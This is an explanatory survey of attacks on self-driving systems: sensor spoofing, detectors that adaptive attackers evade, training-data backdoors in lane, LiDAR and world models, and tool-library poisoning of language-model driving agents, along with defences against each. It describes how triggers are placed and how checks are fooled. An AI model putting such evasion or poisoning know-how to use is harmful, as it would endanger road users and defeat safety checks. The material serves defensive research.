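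Two programs can also cross-check a single image. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compared a network that draws boxes around objects with one that traces their outlines. An attack optimised for one network usually affects the other differently. Their score is

score = 2 × B × S / (B + S)

where B is the share of boxes with a matching outline and S is the share of outlines with a matching box. For one pair of networks, the average score was 0.91 on clean images and 0.1 when the attack targeted the boxes. The best pairs reached an AUC of 0.999. The method processed 20 images per second, so each image took 50 milliseconds.

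The main test altered every pixel digitally and caused errors all over the image. Hiding one object would lower the score much less. If one network finds ten objects and the other finds nine of them, the score is still 0.95, above the clean average. The check also reportedly caught a physical patch that hid traffic signs, so it can detect some local attacks.

An end-to-end driving network may not produce a list of objects to check, so *AD²* (2026) trains a classifier on the camera images instead. The classifier looks for disagreement between three overlapping cameras and between successive moments. It was tested on the assumption that attackers did not know about the check.

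### Maps and planned manoeuvres

A car can use a map to check anything that stays in one place. The map can show that the camera has missed a stop sign, or that the car's reported position is inside a building. It can't show whether a pedestrian is real, and roadworks can make the map and sensors disagree without an attack. The check also requires an accurate position. If the position is wrong by 5 metres, the software may look for a sign that belongs to a parallel road. The inertial check by Nagata and colleagues can help because it tests the position without using the map.

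A monitor on the planned manoeuvre works at the other end of the chain. Stopping from speed v within distance s requires a deceleration of

v² / (2 × s)

A car travelling at 60 km/h must slow by about 2.3 metres per second squared to stop within 60 metres of first braking for an obstacle. A monitor could flag a plan that brakes three times as hard. Zhang and colleagues find that such monitors work best against large or persistent errors and often miss subtle ones.

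If the monitor uses the same false information about the road as the planner, it may approve a dangerous plan. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control machines, describes how a manipulated observation can lead to a plausible plan, which a working controller then carries out accurately. The monitor needs at least one source of evidence that the attacker has not altered.

### The cost of false alarms

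A check that wrongly flags 1 percent of frames at 10 frames per second raises a false alarm about every 10 seconds. If the car reacts only to three flagged frames in a row, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.01³, or one in a million, which is about one every 28 hours. Waiting for three frames takes 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 5 metres.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but the cause of an error often lasts for many frames. If a lorry behind a pedestrian fills the expected shadow with points, the lorry will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. The last column of the table assumes that half of all wrongly flagged frames are followed by another wrongly flagged frame.

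| Frames wrongly flagged | Average time between alarms: any flagged frame | Three in a row, independent errors | Three in a row, half of errors repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 s | 28 hours | 80 s |
| 3.3% | 3 s | 48 min | 24 s |
| 5% | 2 s | 14 min | 16 s |
| 6.9% | 1.4 s | 5 min | 12 s |

The lower three rates are those reported for VOGUES, PercepGuard and Shadow-Catcher, applied here to whole frames for illustration. Shadow-Catcher's rate is per object, so if the errors were independent, it would falsely flag at least one object in about half of all scans of a street with ten real objects.

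One false alarm per car every 28 hours adds up to more than 100 an hour for a fleet with 3,000 cars on the road. If a car met a real attack once in 10,000 hours of driving, there would be about 360 false alarms for every justified one. Waiting for three frames also means that the car detects some attacks late or not at all. A check that catches 94 percent of attacked frames flags the first three in a row only 83 percent of the time, again assuming independence.

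A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean images. For one network in Chen and colleagues' study, a threshold of 0.75 would flag clean images and a threshold of 0.2 would miss attacks. Zhang and colleagues suggest assessing the risk of each situation and using more of the car's defences in dangerous ones. A car could, for example, use a stricter threshold near a crossing than on an empty road.

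### Attackers who know the check

An adaptive attacker designs the false data to pass a known check. The search for a pattern then has two aims, which it combines in a weighted sum:

(1 − β) × failure to deceive the car + β × disagreement the check would notice

A higher β makes the pattern harder to detect but usually less harmful. When Chen and colleagues attacked their own check this way, the score rose from 0.1 to 0.52, while both networks still missed or misplaced almost everything. The AUC fell only to 0.95, so this check still worked fairly well.

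Two other checks, PercepGuard and VOGUES, did worse when an outside team attacked them. *FlyTrap* (2025) tested them on drones that follow a person by camera, not on cars. A pattern printed on an umbrella made the tracking software draw too small a box, so the drone moved closer. The table shows how often each check raised an alarm, averaged over four tracking programs.

| Check | No attack | Ordinary attack | Attack adapted to the check |
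|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

VOGUES still raised an alarm in about half of cases, but a harmless umbrella set it off 66.3 percent of the time, so an alarm was weak evidence of an attack. Adapting the pattern lowered the attack's success score by about 10 percentage points at most, and raised the score on one tracker.

VOGUES' developers had reported that an adaptive attack would need changes 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks. That limits an attacker who has to keep the pattern faint, but a pattern printed on a large surface doesn't need to be faint. The FlyTrap team had to rebuild the part of VOGUES that its developers had not released, so the original might perform somewhat differently.

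The version of PercepGuard in the drone test used only bounding boxes. In Man and colleagues' own tests, adaptive attacks reduced its detection rate to 85.6 percent. The rate returned to 99 percent in simulation when the program also considered the car's speed and its speed relative to the object. An attacker can make another car's box tall and narrow like a person's, but a person could not plausibly keep the same distance from a fast-moving car. *PhySense* extends this idea by checking several objects and their relationships together. It runs parts of the check in parallel to meet the control deadline, and reports that the check resisted adaptive attacks.

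### Ignoring a sensor, slowing down or stopping

To ignore a false sensor, the car must know which one is false, and a disagreement between two sensors does not show which. *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, 2022) describes a method that compares depth measurements in groups of three. For example, with sensors A, B, C and D, the software can test the groups ABD, ACD and BCD. If only A is false, the measurements in ABD and ACD disagree, but those in BCD agree. If only D is false, the measurements disagree in all three groups. With one LiDAR and n cameras, the method can identify up to n − 2 attacked sensors, so a car with three cameras can identify one.

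Spencer Hallyburton, then a doctoral candidate at Duke University, told Inside Autonomous Vehicles that no software had been validated well enough to judge whether a LiDAR and a stereo camera agree, or to decide what to do if they don't.

Filtering the data instead of discarding it may not be enough. *Cyberattack Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Systems* (2025) describes a detector that recognised simulated attacks with more than 95 percent accuracy. But filtering could not recover the scene when the colour and depth cameras were attacked, and those attacks still caused 30 to 45 percent trajectory drift.

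Slowing down requires less certainty about the cause of a failed check. At 60 km/h, a car that waits 0.3 seconds for a check and then brakes hard needs about 25 metres to stop. At 30 km/h it needs 7.5 metres, which is within Shadow-Catcher's 10-metre range. A false alarm delays the car by a few seconds, provided that it does not brake so sharply that the vehicle behind hits it.

Handing over to a person takes much longer. If someone needs 5 seconds to understand the scene, a car at 60 km/h travels 83 metres in that time. A robotaxi often has nobody in the driving seat, and remote staff may see only the same falsified images. A person cannot replace the car's emergency response, but can help decide how to continue once the car has slowed or stopped.

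Stopping whenever a check fails gives some attackers what they want, even though it seems the safest choice. Zhang and colleagues describe research in which objects placed at selected points made a planner brake or detour unnecessarily. They also propose, but did not test, a sequence of attacks that would block a car at a junction permanently. If the car stops at every alarm, an attacker can use obviously false data instead of creating a convincing pedestrian, and a more sensitive check makes this easier.

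A car can limit this risk by slowing down first, continuing on the sensors that still agree, and stopping only if they no longer show a clear path. It can then stop out of traffic instead of where the attacker chose. This requires a backup controller that can drive with reduced sensing, and *AD²* leaves switching to such a controller for future work. An attacker who disturbs every useful sensor can still force a stop.

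### On the car or on a server

Like other urgent decisions, checks that affect immediate braking should run on the car. Most published running times come from desktop computers, so they do not show how fast these checks would run on a car's computer while it is also handling the driving.

A remote server is more useful for slower checks. It can detect that several cars braked at the same place for an object that later cars drove straight through. It can also examine stored recordings, as Hau and colleagues suggest doing with Shadow-Catcher, and calculate new thresholds for the fleet. These checks come too late to help the first car but may protect those that follow.

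A server can also check which software a car is running. In hardware attestation, a protected chip calculates a fingerprint of each program as the computer starts:

new fingerprint = hash(old fingerprint, next program)

A hash is a short number that changes unpredictably if even one bit of its input changes. The chip uses a secret key to sign the final hash and a random number from the server, which prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. The server then compares the hash with the expected one. This can expose altered driving software, or malicious code in a LiDAR that has such a chip.

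A correct fingerprint proves which programs the computer loaded, not that they are free of flaws or that nobody has tampered with them since. A model with a hidden backdoor will pass the check if the company approved it. An approved update can also change how a detector behaves, so old alarm thresholds no longer fit. A second survey, *Physical AI* (2026), lists as an open problem how to decide which safety guarantees need retesting after an update.

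A correct software fingerprint, like a valid signature on a message, does not show that a measurement is true. Attestation checks the software that handles the measurement, so it cannot detect a spoofing attack that changes the light or radio waves reaching the sensor.

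## How does poisoned training data change what a driving system does?

An attacker who alters some of a driving model's training examples changes what it learns, because the model adjusts its parameters until its outputs match the answers in those examples. The answers are labelled boxes around the objects in each image for a camera detector, and what an experienced driver did next for a model that drives the car.

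### Four kinds of poisoning

General degradation makes the model worse at its whole task. The attacker corrupts many training examples, for instance by randomly moving the boxes that mark objects, and the model misses more objects as a result. Developers can notice this fairly easily because accuracy drops in ordinary tests.

Label flipping changes labels in the training data, such as from stop sign to speed limit, without changing the sensor data. If 5 percent of otherwise similar stop signs are mislabeled this way, the model that best fits the data assigns these signs a 95 percent probability of being a stop sign and a 5 percent probability of being a speed limit, so it still reports a stop sign. To change that result, the attacker has to flip more than half of the labels or concentrate the flips on a narrow group of signs that the model can distinguish from the rest.

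A backdoor creates such a group artificially. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small sticker, to a few stop signs and relabels only those as speed limit signs. The correct labels no longer contradict the false ones, because the model can learn to classify stop signs as speed limit signs only when they have the sticker.

Clean-label poisoning leaves every training label correct, so a reviewer who compares the images with their labels finds no mistakes. The attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the label the attacker wants, such as images recorded while the driver was accelerating. The model learns to associate the trigger with accelerating, and may then accelerate when the trigger appears at a red light.

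### Why test scores stay high

When the training data contain a backdoor, training minimises

(1 − p) × loss on clean examples + p × loss on triggered examples

where p is the poisoning rate and the loss on triggered examples compares the model's outputs with the attacker's answers. Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, express their attack on a driving model as a weighted sum of this kind.

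Suppose p, the share of training examples that contain the trigger, is 5 percent, and the loss on clean examples is 0.2. If a model that ignores the trigger has a loss of 3 on the triggered examples, its total loss is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.34. If the model learns the trigger and its loss on those examples also falls to 0.2, the total drops to 0.2. Ordinary training therefore favours the backdoor, and the attacker doesn't need to control the training process. The loss on clean examples need not rise, because they don't contain the trigger.

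Developers usually test a model on scenes without the trigger, so their scores measure only how it performs on clean data. Even if one test image in 10,000 contained the trigger, failing on it would lower accuracy by just 0.01 percentage points. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores in a racing game of 841 for clean models and 839 for poisoned ones. Shuai and colleagues' poisoned models did slightly better than the clean one on two standard measures, the realism of predicted video and the accuracy of planned paths.

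### Ways into the training data

In driving experiments, researchers usually put the poisoned examples into the training set themselves and then measure how the trained model behaves. A high success rate therefore indicates the damage an attacker could do after gaining access to the training data, but not how likely an attacker is to gain that access.

The best evidence on poisoning public datasets comes from outside driving. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2024), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed that some large image datasets were lists of web addresses, and that an attacker could buy expired addresses and replace the pictures. Driving datasets are usually fixed collections of recordings, so this method does not directly apply to them. An attacker could instead release an altered copy of a dataset. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) assume this scenario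 in *MOBA* but did not test whether anyone would download the copy.

Labelling contractors have legitimate access to the training data. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, note that two well-known driving datasets, nuScenes and PandaSet, credit the company Scale AI for labelling. A third, BDD100K, used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. This shows that outsiders handle the data, but not that any of them has poisoned it. Someone who draws boxes can delete a pedestrian's box, but the attack that Chen and colleagues tested also requires changing the car's recorded actions, which a labelling job might not allow.

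Downloaded models carry a different risk because the developer may never see the data used to train them. *BadDreamer* provides partial evidence of this risk. It poisoned one network, froze it, and trained a separate planning network on top of it with clean data, but the backdoor still changed the planned path. A company could therefore check all of its own data and still build a compromised system on someone else's model.

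An attacker might poison training data by staging scenes for a fleet's cameras to record, but this remains conjecture. If a scene stays in view for 5 seconds and a car records 10 frames per second, the attacker gets 50 frames per pass, or 1,000 over 20 passes. But the attacker does not choose which frames the company keeps or how it labels them. The attacker would probably have to use clean-label poisoning, with the trigger in view whenever passing cars happen to do what the attacker wants a later model to do. Automatic labelling could make the attack easier, because an object that fools the labelling program would produce false labels.

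### Backdoors in lane detection

*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses triggers that look normal on a road, either a patch of mud or a traffic cone. The method, DBALD, first calculates where in the image a small change would most affect a lane detector. An image generator then adds the trigger there, with two extra terms in its objective to keep nearby lane markings and vehicles intact.

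The researchers altered 10 percent of the training images and tested three effects on the lanes the model detects: all of them disappear, they shift sideways by 60 pixels, or they rotate by 9 degrees. Success is the share of lanes that disappear for the first effect, and the share of lane points within 20 pixels of the attacker's false lanes for the other two. The table shows averages with the mud trigger. The motorway averages leave out rotation.

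| Lane detector | Accuracy on clean city images: clean model | Accuracy on clean city images: poisoned model | Attack success, city | Attack success, motorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 75.0% | 74.2% | 76.4% | 90.8% |
| ADNet | 85.5% | 82.4% | 66.5% | 80.7% |
| SCNN | 69.8% | 68.8% | 70.7% | 93.5% |
| RESA | 79.0% | 77.4% | 73.4% | 95.4% |

The attack succeeded less often in the city partly because lane detection is hard there. LaneATT places only about 75 percent of lane points correctly on clean city images, so it could hardly follow false lanes much more precisely. ADNet resisted the attack best but also lost the most accuracy on clean images, about 3 percentage points. A developer could notice that loss only by comparing the model with one trained on clean data.

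Choosing where to place the trigger helped less than its role in the method suggests. For LaneATT on city images, random placement reduced the attack's success rate from 74 to 69 percent when the attack shifted the lanes, and by less than one percentage point when it removed them. An attacker could therefore still succeed without putting the mud in exactly the right place.

For the physical test, the team photographed two kinds of cone on closed roads, by day and at night. The shift attack succeeded on 57 percent of 100 images. Digitally adding rain, blur or partial obstruction lowered the success rate to between 45 and 49 percent. The result is evidence that a backdoor learned from edited images can respond to a real object. But the test used still images, so it does not show whether the false lanes would last long enough to steer a car out of its lane.

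### Backdoors in LiDAR detection

A LiDAR records the strength of each echo as well as its position. A shiny surface returns a strong echo only when it faces the sensor almost directly, while a matt surface scatters light in many directions and returns a similar echo from different angles. Earlier attacks mostly did not account for this difference, so a trigger that worked in edited data often failed outdoors. *MOBA* models how the trigger's material reflects laser light, so that the simulated points in the training data resemble those from the real object.

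The trigger is a flat object disguised as an ordinary car sticker and placed on the rear window. It stands out there because glass returns few LiDAR points. The attacker needs to know the LiDAR's wavelength, which manufacturers often publish, but doesn't need to know the design of the detection network.

Chaturvedi and colleagues poisoned 15 percent of the 3,712 training scans in KITTI, a public driving dataset. They then recorded about 500 matched camera images and LiDAR scans outdoors with a real trigger on a vehicle. In the main test, the attack aimed to make the poisoned model shrink the box it draws around that vehicle. They measured success as the proportion by which the boxes shrank, which was 90 to 94 percent for three LiDAR detectors. Two earlier attacks reached 34 to 50 percent in the same test.

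Adding a camera did not prevent the shrinking attack, which had a 95.9 percent success rate against a model that combines both sensors, even though the attackers had poisoned only its LiDAR data. Making the vehicle disappear was harder against the combined model, where the attack removed 58 percent of boxes, compared with 95 percent for one of the LiDAR detectors. The camera may have helped preserve some detections, but the two networks also differ in other ways.

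With 5 percent of the scans poisoned, the attack's success rate at shrinking boxes fell to 70 percent for that LiDAR detector and 65 percent for the combined model. The four networks date from 2018 and 2019, so current detectors may respond differently. As in the lane test, no car acted on the false detections.

### Changing the label of every pixel

Segmentation networks assign a class, such as road, car or person, to each pixel, so an attacker can do more than hide an object. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested six attacks on images from BDD100K. The first four made the network label cars as people, cars as road, road as cars, and pavement as road. The fifth affected only the car that carried the trigger, and the sixth worked only when the trigger was on a red car.

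The triggers were faint geometric shapes added digitally. The success rate is the share of targeted pixels that the network assigned to the attacker's class. With 5 percent of the training images poisoned, the success rate ranged from 85 percent for the single-car attack to 93 percent for the attack that made the network label road as cars. The paper's headline results of 91 to 98 percent match those it lists for a poisoning rate of 20 percent. Three transformer networks, a newer design, were about as vulnerable.

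Attack success also depended on what the attacker wanted to hide. The poisoned model labeled 94 percent of car pixels as road, compared with 75 percent for pedestrians, 41 percent for riders and 1 percent for trains. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low figure for trains to how rarely they appear in the data. Altering a fixed share of images yields few poisoned examples of a rare object, so a single overall poisoning rate can mask large differences between classes.

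Moving the trigger from the centre of the car to a random place outside it reduced the attack's success at hiding cars from 94 to 70 percent. The researchers suggest that an attacker could print the shapes and attach them to parked vehicles or pavements, but they did not test printed triggers.

### Learning from a driver's examples

Imitation learning trains a model to copy recorded driving. It suits clean-label poisoning because an attacker can alter the images without changing the recorded actions. Kalra and colleagues used a racing game in which the model receives a small image of the track and chooses one of five actions: accelerate, brake, turn left, turn right or do nothing. They added a red square, three pixels wide, to 5 percent of the images in which the driver accelerated, or 2.31 percent of the whole dataset.

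Poisoned models output "accelerate" for about 96 percent of images with the square, compared with about 31 percent for clean models. With a patch of random-looking noise, which is harder to spot, the figure was 80 percent at the same poisoning rate. Normal scores fell sharply only when the attacker marked more than about 70 to 80 percent of the accelerating images, far more than the attack needed.

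The harm depended heavily on timing. Accelerating on a straight section changes little, whereas accelerating in a sharp bend can take the car off the track and into situations that the recordings never covered. The attacker could show the red square 100 times. Showing it at random moments reduced the average score only from 833 to 795. When the attacker waited until the model had very high confidence in a different action, the average fell to −4,732, although results varied widely between runs.

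Such timing requires the attacker to read the model's action probabilities during the drive and to edit its camera image. Someone with that much access to a real car could probably do harm without a backdoor. A roadside trigger would be more practical, and the attacker could approximate good timing by placing it at a bend.

### Other cars as the trigger

Offline reinforcement learning also uses recorded drives, but each action comes with a reward, and the model learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. An attacker can pair a trigger with a dangerous action and raise that action's reward, so that the model learns to prefer it when the trigger appears.

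In Chen and colleagues' attack, the trigger is the movement of other vehicles. For example, the victim might suddenly turn left or brake after two cars pass it at the same time. The attacker needs only two drivers who can coordinate, without a sticker or access to the victim's sensors. To generate examples of these movements, the researchers simulated cars with different starting positions and speeds and kept the drives that matched a formal description of where each car must be and when.

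The first poisoned models failed in 78 to 100 percent of drives in which the other cars' movements only resembled the trigger. The researchers then added training examples of similar movements, such as a single car passing, together with the correct response. This reduced this failure rate to between 0 and 13 percent. They added as many of these examples as poisoned drives, so the stated poisoning rate of 10 percent understates how much data the attacker has to contribute.

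The closed-loop tests ran in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. A drive counted as a failure if the car did not reach its destination safely. The table shows the failure rates for the learning algorithm used in the main test when the attacker's goal was a sudden left turn.

| Situation | Easy routes | Medium routes | Hard routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0% | 23% | 18% |
| Poisoned models, no trigger | 0% | 15–34% | 21–33% |
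| Two cars pass at the same time | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One car passes while another overtakes | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| One car brakes ahead while another overtakes | 90% | 73% | 56% |

The most complicated movement was the least reliable trigger. On hard routes, the backdoor also visibly worsened driving without any trigger, with the poisoned models failing more often than the clean one. A second reinforcement learning algorithm failed in 69 to 83 percent of triggered drives. A model that simply imitated the recordings failed in 31 to 90 percent, but it drove poorly even before the attack.

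The paper calls these systems end-to-end, but the simulator gave them ready-made information about the car's motion and surroundings instead of camera images or point clouds. In a real car, perception errors could make a trigger harder to distinguish from a near miss. Ordinary traffic could also reproduce the trigger movement by chance and make the car swerve.

### A world model that erases a rider

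A planning network can choose a path using a world model's internal representation of how the scene will develop. *BadDreamer* attacks the world model by poisoning its training data. Each training example contains four observed video frames followed by four future frames. In the poisoned examples, the researchers inserted an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the observed frames but left the future frames unchanged. Each set of frames looks normal on its own, but together they teach the model to predict that this rider will disappear.

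The planning network then receives a prediction that shows a clear road. In one illustrated scene, a clean system steered around the rider, while the poisoned one continued straight ahead. The researchers count the attack as an end-to-end success only if the rider is missing from all four predicted frames and the planned path continues forward when the car should slow down or give way.

| Input | Rider or bicycle erased | Unsafe path | Both |
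|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model, yellow-helmeted rider | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| Poisoned model, rider in blue | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
| Poisoned model, yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |
| Clean model, yellow-helmeted rider | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |

These results are for a poisoning rate of 5 percent. At 2.5 percent, end-to-end success was 70 percent. The backdoor responds mainly to its trigger, but the system also fails on a quarter to a third of look-alikes. These failures could put other cyclists at risk, and might also help a tester discover that something is wrong.

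The trigger's success rate was 86.2 percent when the rider was visible in all four observed frames. It fell to 64.8 percent when the test also included scenes with the rider in only some of those frames. A real rider who passes behind parked cars might therefore activate the backdoor less reliably.

Shuai and colleagues inserted the rider digitally and compared planned paths with the correct response, so the car never drove on its own predictions. In a closed-loop test, the system would keep receiving new images and might detect the rider again. The paper lists only 28 triggered validation windows for the 5 percent setting, so the percentages may be based on few examples. The experiment used one camera and one publicly available system. A LiDAR detection from a separate network could still contradict the prediction of a clear road.

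### Driving systems built on language models

Poisoned training data can also corrupt the text that a vision-language model produces. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier backdoor attacks made such a model issue dangerous driving instructions when an everyday physical object, such as a balloon, appeared in the camera image. The harmful instruction can be a plausible sentence that another part of the system carries out.

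Some systems divide the work among several language-model programs, called agents, which handle perception, memory, reasoning and planning. The agents call software tools from a shared library, for example to list nearby objects or predict their paths. Long and Li (2025), in *FuncPoison*, attack this library by adding or altering tool descriptions so that an agent selects a malicious tool, whose false result then passes to the other agents. They report success rates above 86 percent on two such systems.

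Despite its name, *FuncPoison* leaves the training data and the model's parameters unchanged and takes effect while the system is running. Restoring the original library would remove the malicious tool, but retraining the model on clean data would not. A training-time backdoor, by contrast, compromises the model itself and can leave the surrounding software intact.

### Share or number?

Poisoning 2.5 percent of a dataset means altering 1,000 frames out of 40,000, or a million out of 40 million. If an attack's success depends on the share of frames poisoned, large companies gain protection by collecting more data. If it depends on the number, 1,000 frames could be enough in both datasets, although they would make up only 0.0025 percent of the larger one.

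For language models, the number of poisoned documents appears to matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

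No published driving study appears to have repeated this test. The experiments on LiDAR detection and world models varied the poisoning rate within a dataset of fixed size, so the share and the number of poisoned samples rose together. The table converts their rates into approximate numbers. Each study measures success differently.

| Study and data | Training examples | Poisoned examples | Attack success |
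|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, motorway lanes | 3,600 | 360 | 81–95% |
| Liao and colleagues, city lanes | 88,000 | 8,800 | 67–76% |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues, one LiDAR detector | 3,712 | 186 | 70% |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues, same detector | 3,712 | 557 | 94% |
| Shuai and colleagues, world model | 28,130 | 853 | 70% |
| Shuai and colleagues, world model | 28,130 | 1,707 | 86% |

The two sets of poisoned world-model examples make up slightly more than 2.5 and 5 percent of the training examples, apparently because the team calculated the rates from training and validation data together. The team edited only 744 and 1,500 images to produce these sets, since overlapping video sequences can reuse the same frames.

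The lane results cannot show whether the damage depends more on the number of poisoned images or on their share of the training data. The 360 poisoned images on the motorway did more damage than the 8,800 in the city, which suggests that share matters more, but the two scenes differ too much in difficulty for a fair comparison. A proper test would train the same model twice with the same 1,000 poisoned frames, adding, for example, 40,000 clean frames the first time and 400,000 the second.

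Clean driving data may also weaken a backdoor in a way that clean text does not, because triggers such as cones, mud and delivery riders occur on ordinary roads, while a nonsense phrase almost never occurs in ordinary documents. Suppose riders who look like the trigger appear in one clean frame in 10,000. A dataset of 40,000 frames contains about four of them, far too few to offset 1,000 poisoned frames. A dataset of 40 million contains about 4,000, all showing riders who do not disappear. If the model cannot distinguish these riders from the inserted ones, it should estimate only a 20 percent chance (1,000 / 5,000) that such a rider disappears.

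More data may therefore weaken backdoors that use common triggers but not those that use rare ones. An attacker can respond by choosing a more unusual object, as Liao and colleagues did by requiring their triggers to differ measurably from harmless patterns in the data. A reviewer can more easily notice an unusual object in a single image, but would have difficulty finding 1,000 such images among 40 million.

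## Can poisoned data or a backdoored model be found before deployment?

A developer can look for poisoning in the training data, the finished model, and the compressed version made for the car's computer. Each method can detect only attacks that leave a particular trace. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, summarise a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. They recommend combining several safeguards because no single one is enough.

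### Where the data came from

A provenance record lists who recorded each drive, who labelled it and which programs changed it. If the record includes a hash of each file, any later change to the file produces a mismatch. This can expose an altered copy of a public dataset if the developer gets the correct hashes from the original publisher. If a labelling contractor later turns out to be dishonest, the developer can use the record to find and remove everything that contractor handled, then retrain the model.

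The method assumes that the data were sound when the record began, so a staged road scene or a false label can have a valid record. Reese and colleagues also consider it impractical for one organisation to fully vet the public datasets and pre-trained models it uses.

### Auditing labels and images

In a label audit, a second person checks a random sample of the training data. If a share p of the examples is poisoned and the reviewer recognises a share r of those, the chance of finding at least one among n examples is

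1 − (1 − p × r)^n

If 5 percent of the images are poisoned, a reviewer who recognizes every poisoned image has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 100. If only 1,000 of 40 million images are poisoned, that chance falls to 0.25 percent.

An audit also depends on poisoned examples looking wrong. A reviewer can spot a pedestrian with no bounding box, but clean-label poisoning leaves every label correct. In the attack by Shuai and colleagues, a reviewer would notice the disappearing rider only by comparing earlier frames with later ones.

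Software also missed most images with natural-looking triggers. When Liao and colleagues used a vision-language model to check a sample of 100 poisoned road images for anomalies, it flagged 6 percent of those with traffic cones and 3 percent of those with mud. Three programs that detect artificially generated images flagged less than 3 percent of the poisoned city images. One of the three had caught 59 percent of the images from an earlier, cruder mud attack. These programs look for traces of editing, which a genuine photograph of a cone would not contain.

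Saving images in a compressed format can disable some triggers by discarding fine detail. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) confirms this for existing invisible triggers but shows that attackers can design triggers to survive compression. A visible object used as a trigger, such as a cone, would probably survive without special design.

### Outliers in the model's features

Before a network gives its answer, it converts the image into a list of numbers called features. A stop sign relabelled as a speed limit still has many of the features of a stop sign, so it may stand apart from genuine speed limit signs. Activation clustering divides each class into two groups and checks whether the smaller one is suspiciously distinct. Another method, spectral signatures, gives each example the score

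((h − μ) · v)²

where h is the example's features, μ is the class average and v is the direction in which the class varies most. The developer then removes the examples with the highest scores.

Both methods assume that poisoning causes the clearest division within a class, but in driving data, darkness, rain or distance may cause a clearer one. Suppose 1,000 of 40,000 frames are poisoned, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the clean frames. It flags 900 poisoned frames and 1,950 clean ones. The clean ones may show an overturned lorry or a person in a wheelchair, and the model needs these frames because such examples are rare. Deleting every flagged frame could therefore make the car less safe, and 100 poisoned frames would remain.

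In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested five standard defences on two small image classifiers, one of them trained on German traffic signs. They planted the backdoor by adding a white square to 10 percent of the training images. Neither clustering nor spectral signatures found it, but they ran the defences on clean reference images, which contain no poisoned examples for these methods to find. The result therefore gives little evidence of how well these methods would work on the poisoned training set.

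### Does augmentation remove the poison?

Developers often enlarge a dataset with altered or generated examples, a practice called augmentation. Some earlier studies found that this weakens poisoning. In the SECRYPT 2026 paper *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks*, Lazrag, Hammi and colleagues tested whether augmentation has this effect on point clouds.

They trained a classifier to distinguish two kinds of object, using 1,500 examples of each. To poison the first class, they randomly deleted half the points from some of its examples and left the labels unchanged. In the augmented version, they trained a generative network on the poisoned class and used the shapes it produced to train the classifier. Both versions used the same amount of training data and were tested on the same 600 clean shapes, 300 of each kind. The table shows how many more objects of the first class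 the classifier missed after poisoning, as a share of all test shapes.

| Poisoning rate in the first class | Added misses without augmentation | Added misses with augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12.0% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% |

Only half the test shapes belonged to the attacked class, so the effect on that class is twice the effect measured across all the test shapes. At the highest poisoning rate, the classifier missed about 12 percent more objects in that class without augmentation and 35 percent more with it. The effect was larger with augmentation probably because the generative network learned from the damaged shapes and produced more like them.

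The experiment used computer-designed shapes, not LiDAR scans of roads, and the poisoning did not plant a backdoor. It also tested only one way of generating data, and rotating real scans or pasting real vehicles into new scenes could have a different effect. The result is good evidence against relying on generated data to clean a dataset, but it does not show that augmentation generally makes poisoning worse.

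### Reconstructing the trigger

A developer who downloads a finished model may have no training data to inspect. Trigger reconstruction needs only the model and some clean images. A method called Neural Cleanse takes each possible answer k and searches for the smallest patch that satisfies

f((1 − m) × x + m × δ) = k for every image x

where f is the model, m marks the area the patch covers and δ is its pattern. A backdoor gives the model a shortcut to one answer, so that answer should need an unusually small patch. In one of Pandey and Ye's classifiers, the backdoor's target class had a patch size of 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1 across all classes. Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in both full-precision models, and the other four defences found it in neither.

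Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021) explain in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* that trigger reconstruction assumes a small trigger and only one or a few target classes. Reese and colleagues nevertheless judge it arguably the most successful approach in their programme, especially for larger models. The main alternative looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. It is faster but much less effective on large, complex models.

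The programme also found that clean models can develop similar weaknesses, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. For example, a model might learn to recognise cows partly by the grass around them. Reconstruction can therefore find a pattern that fools the model even though nobody planted it. Finding such a pattern does not prove there was an attack, though the weakness is still worth fixing.

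### Why driving models are harder to check

Software can search for a backdoor in a classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign by testing each kind as the attacker's possible target. It can't test every possible target in a lane detector, because an attacker can shift a lane by any distance. Object detectors are also harder to search, because they may report ten objects in one image and the attacker may want to hide, shrink or relabel just one of them. Searching for the smallest patch that activates a backdoor is unlikely to reveal a trigger that consists of two cars passing at the same time.

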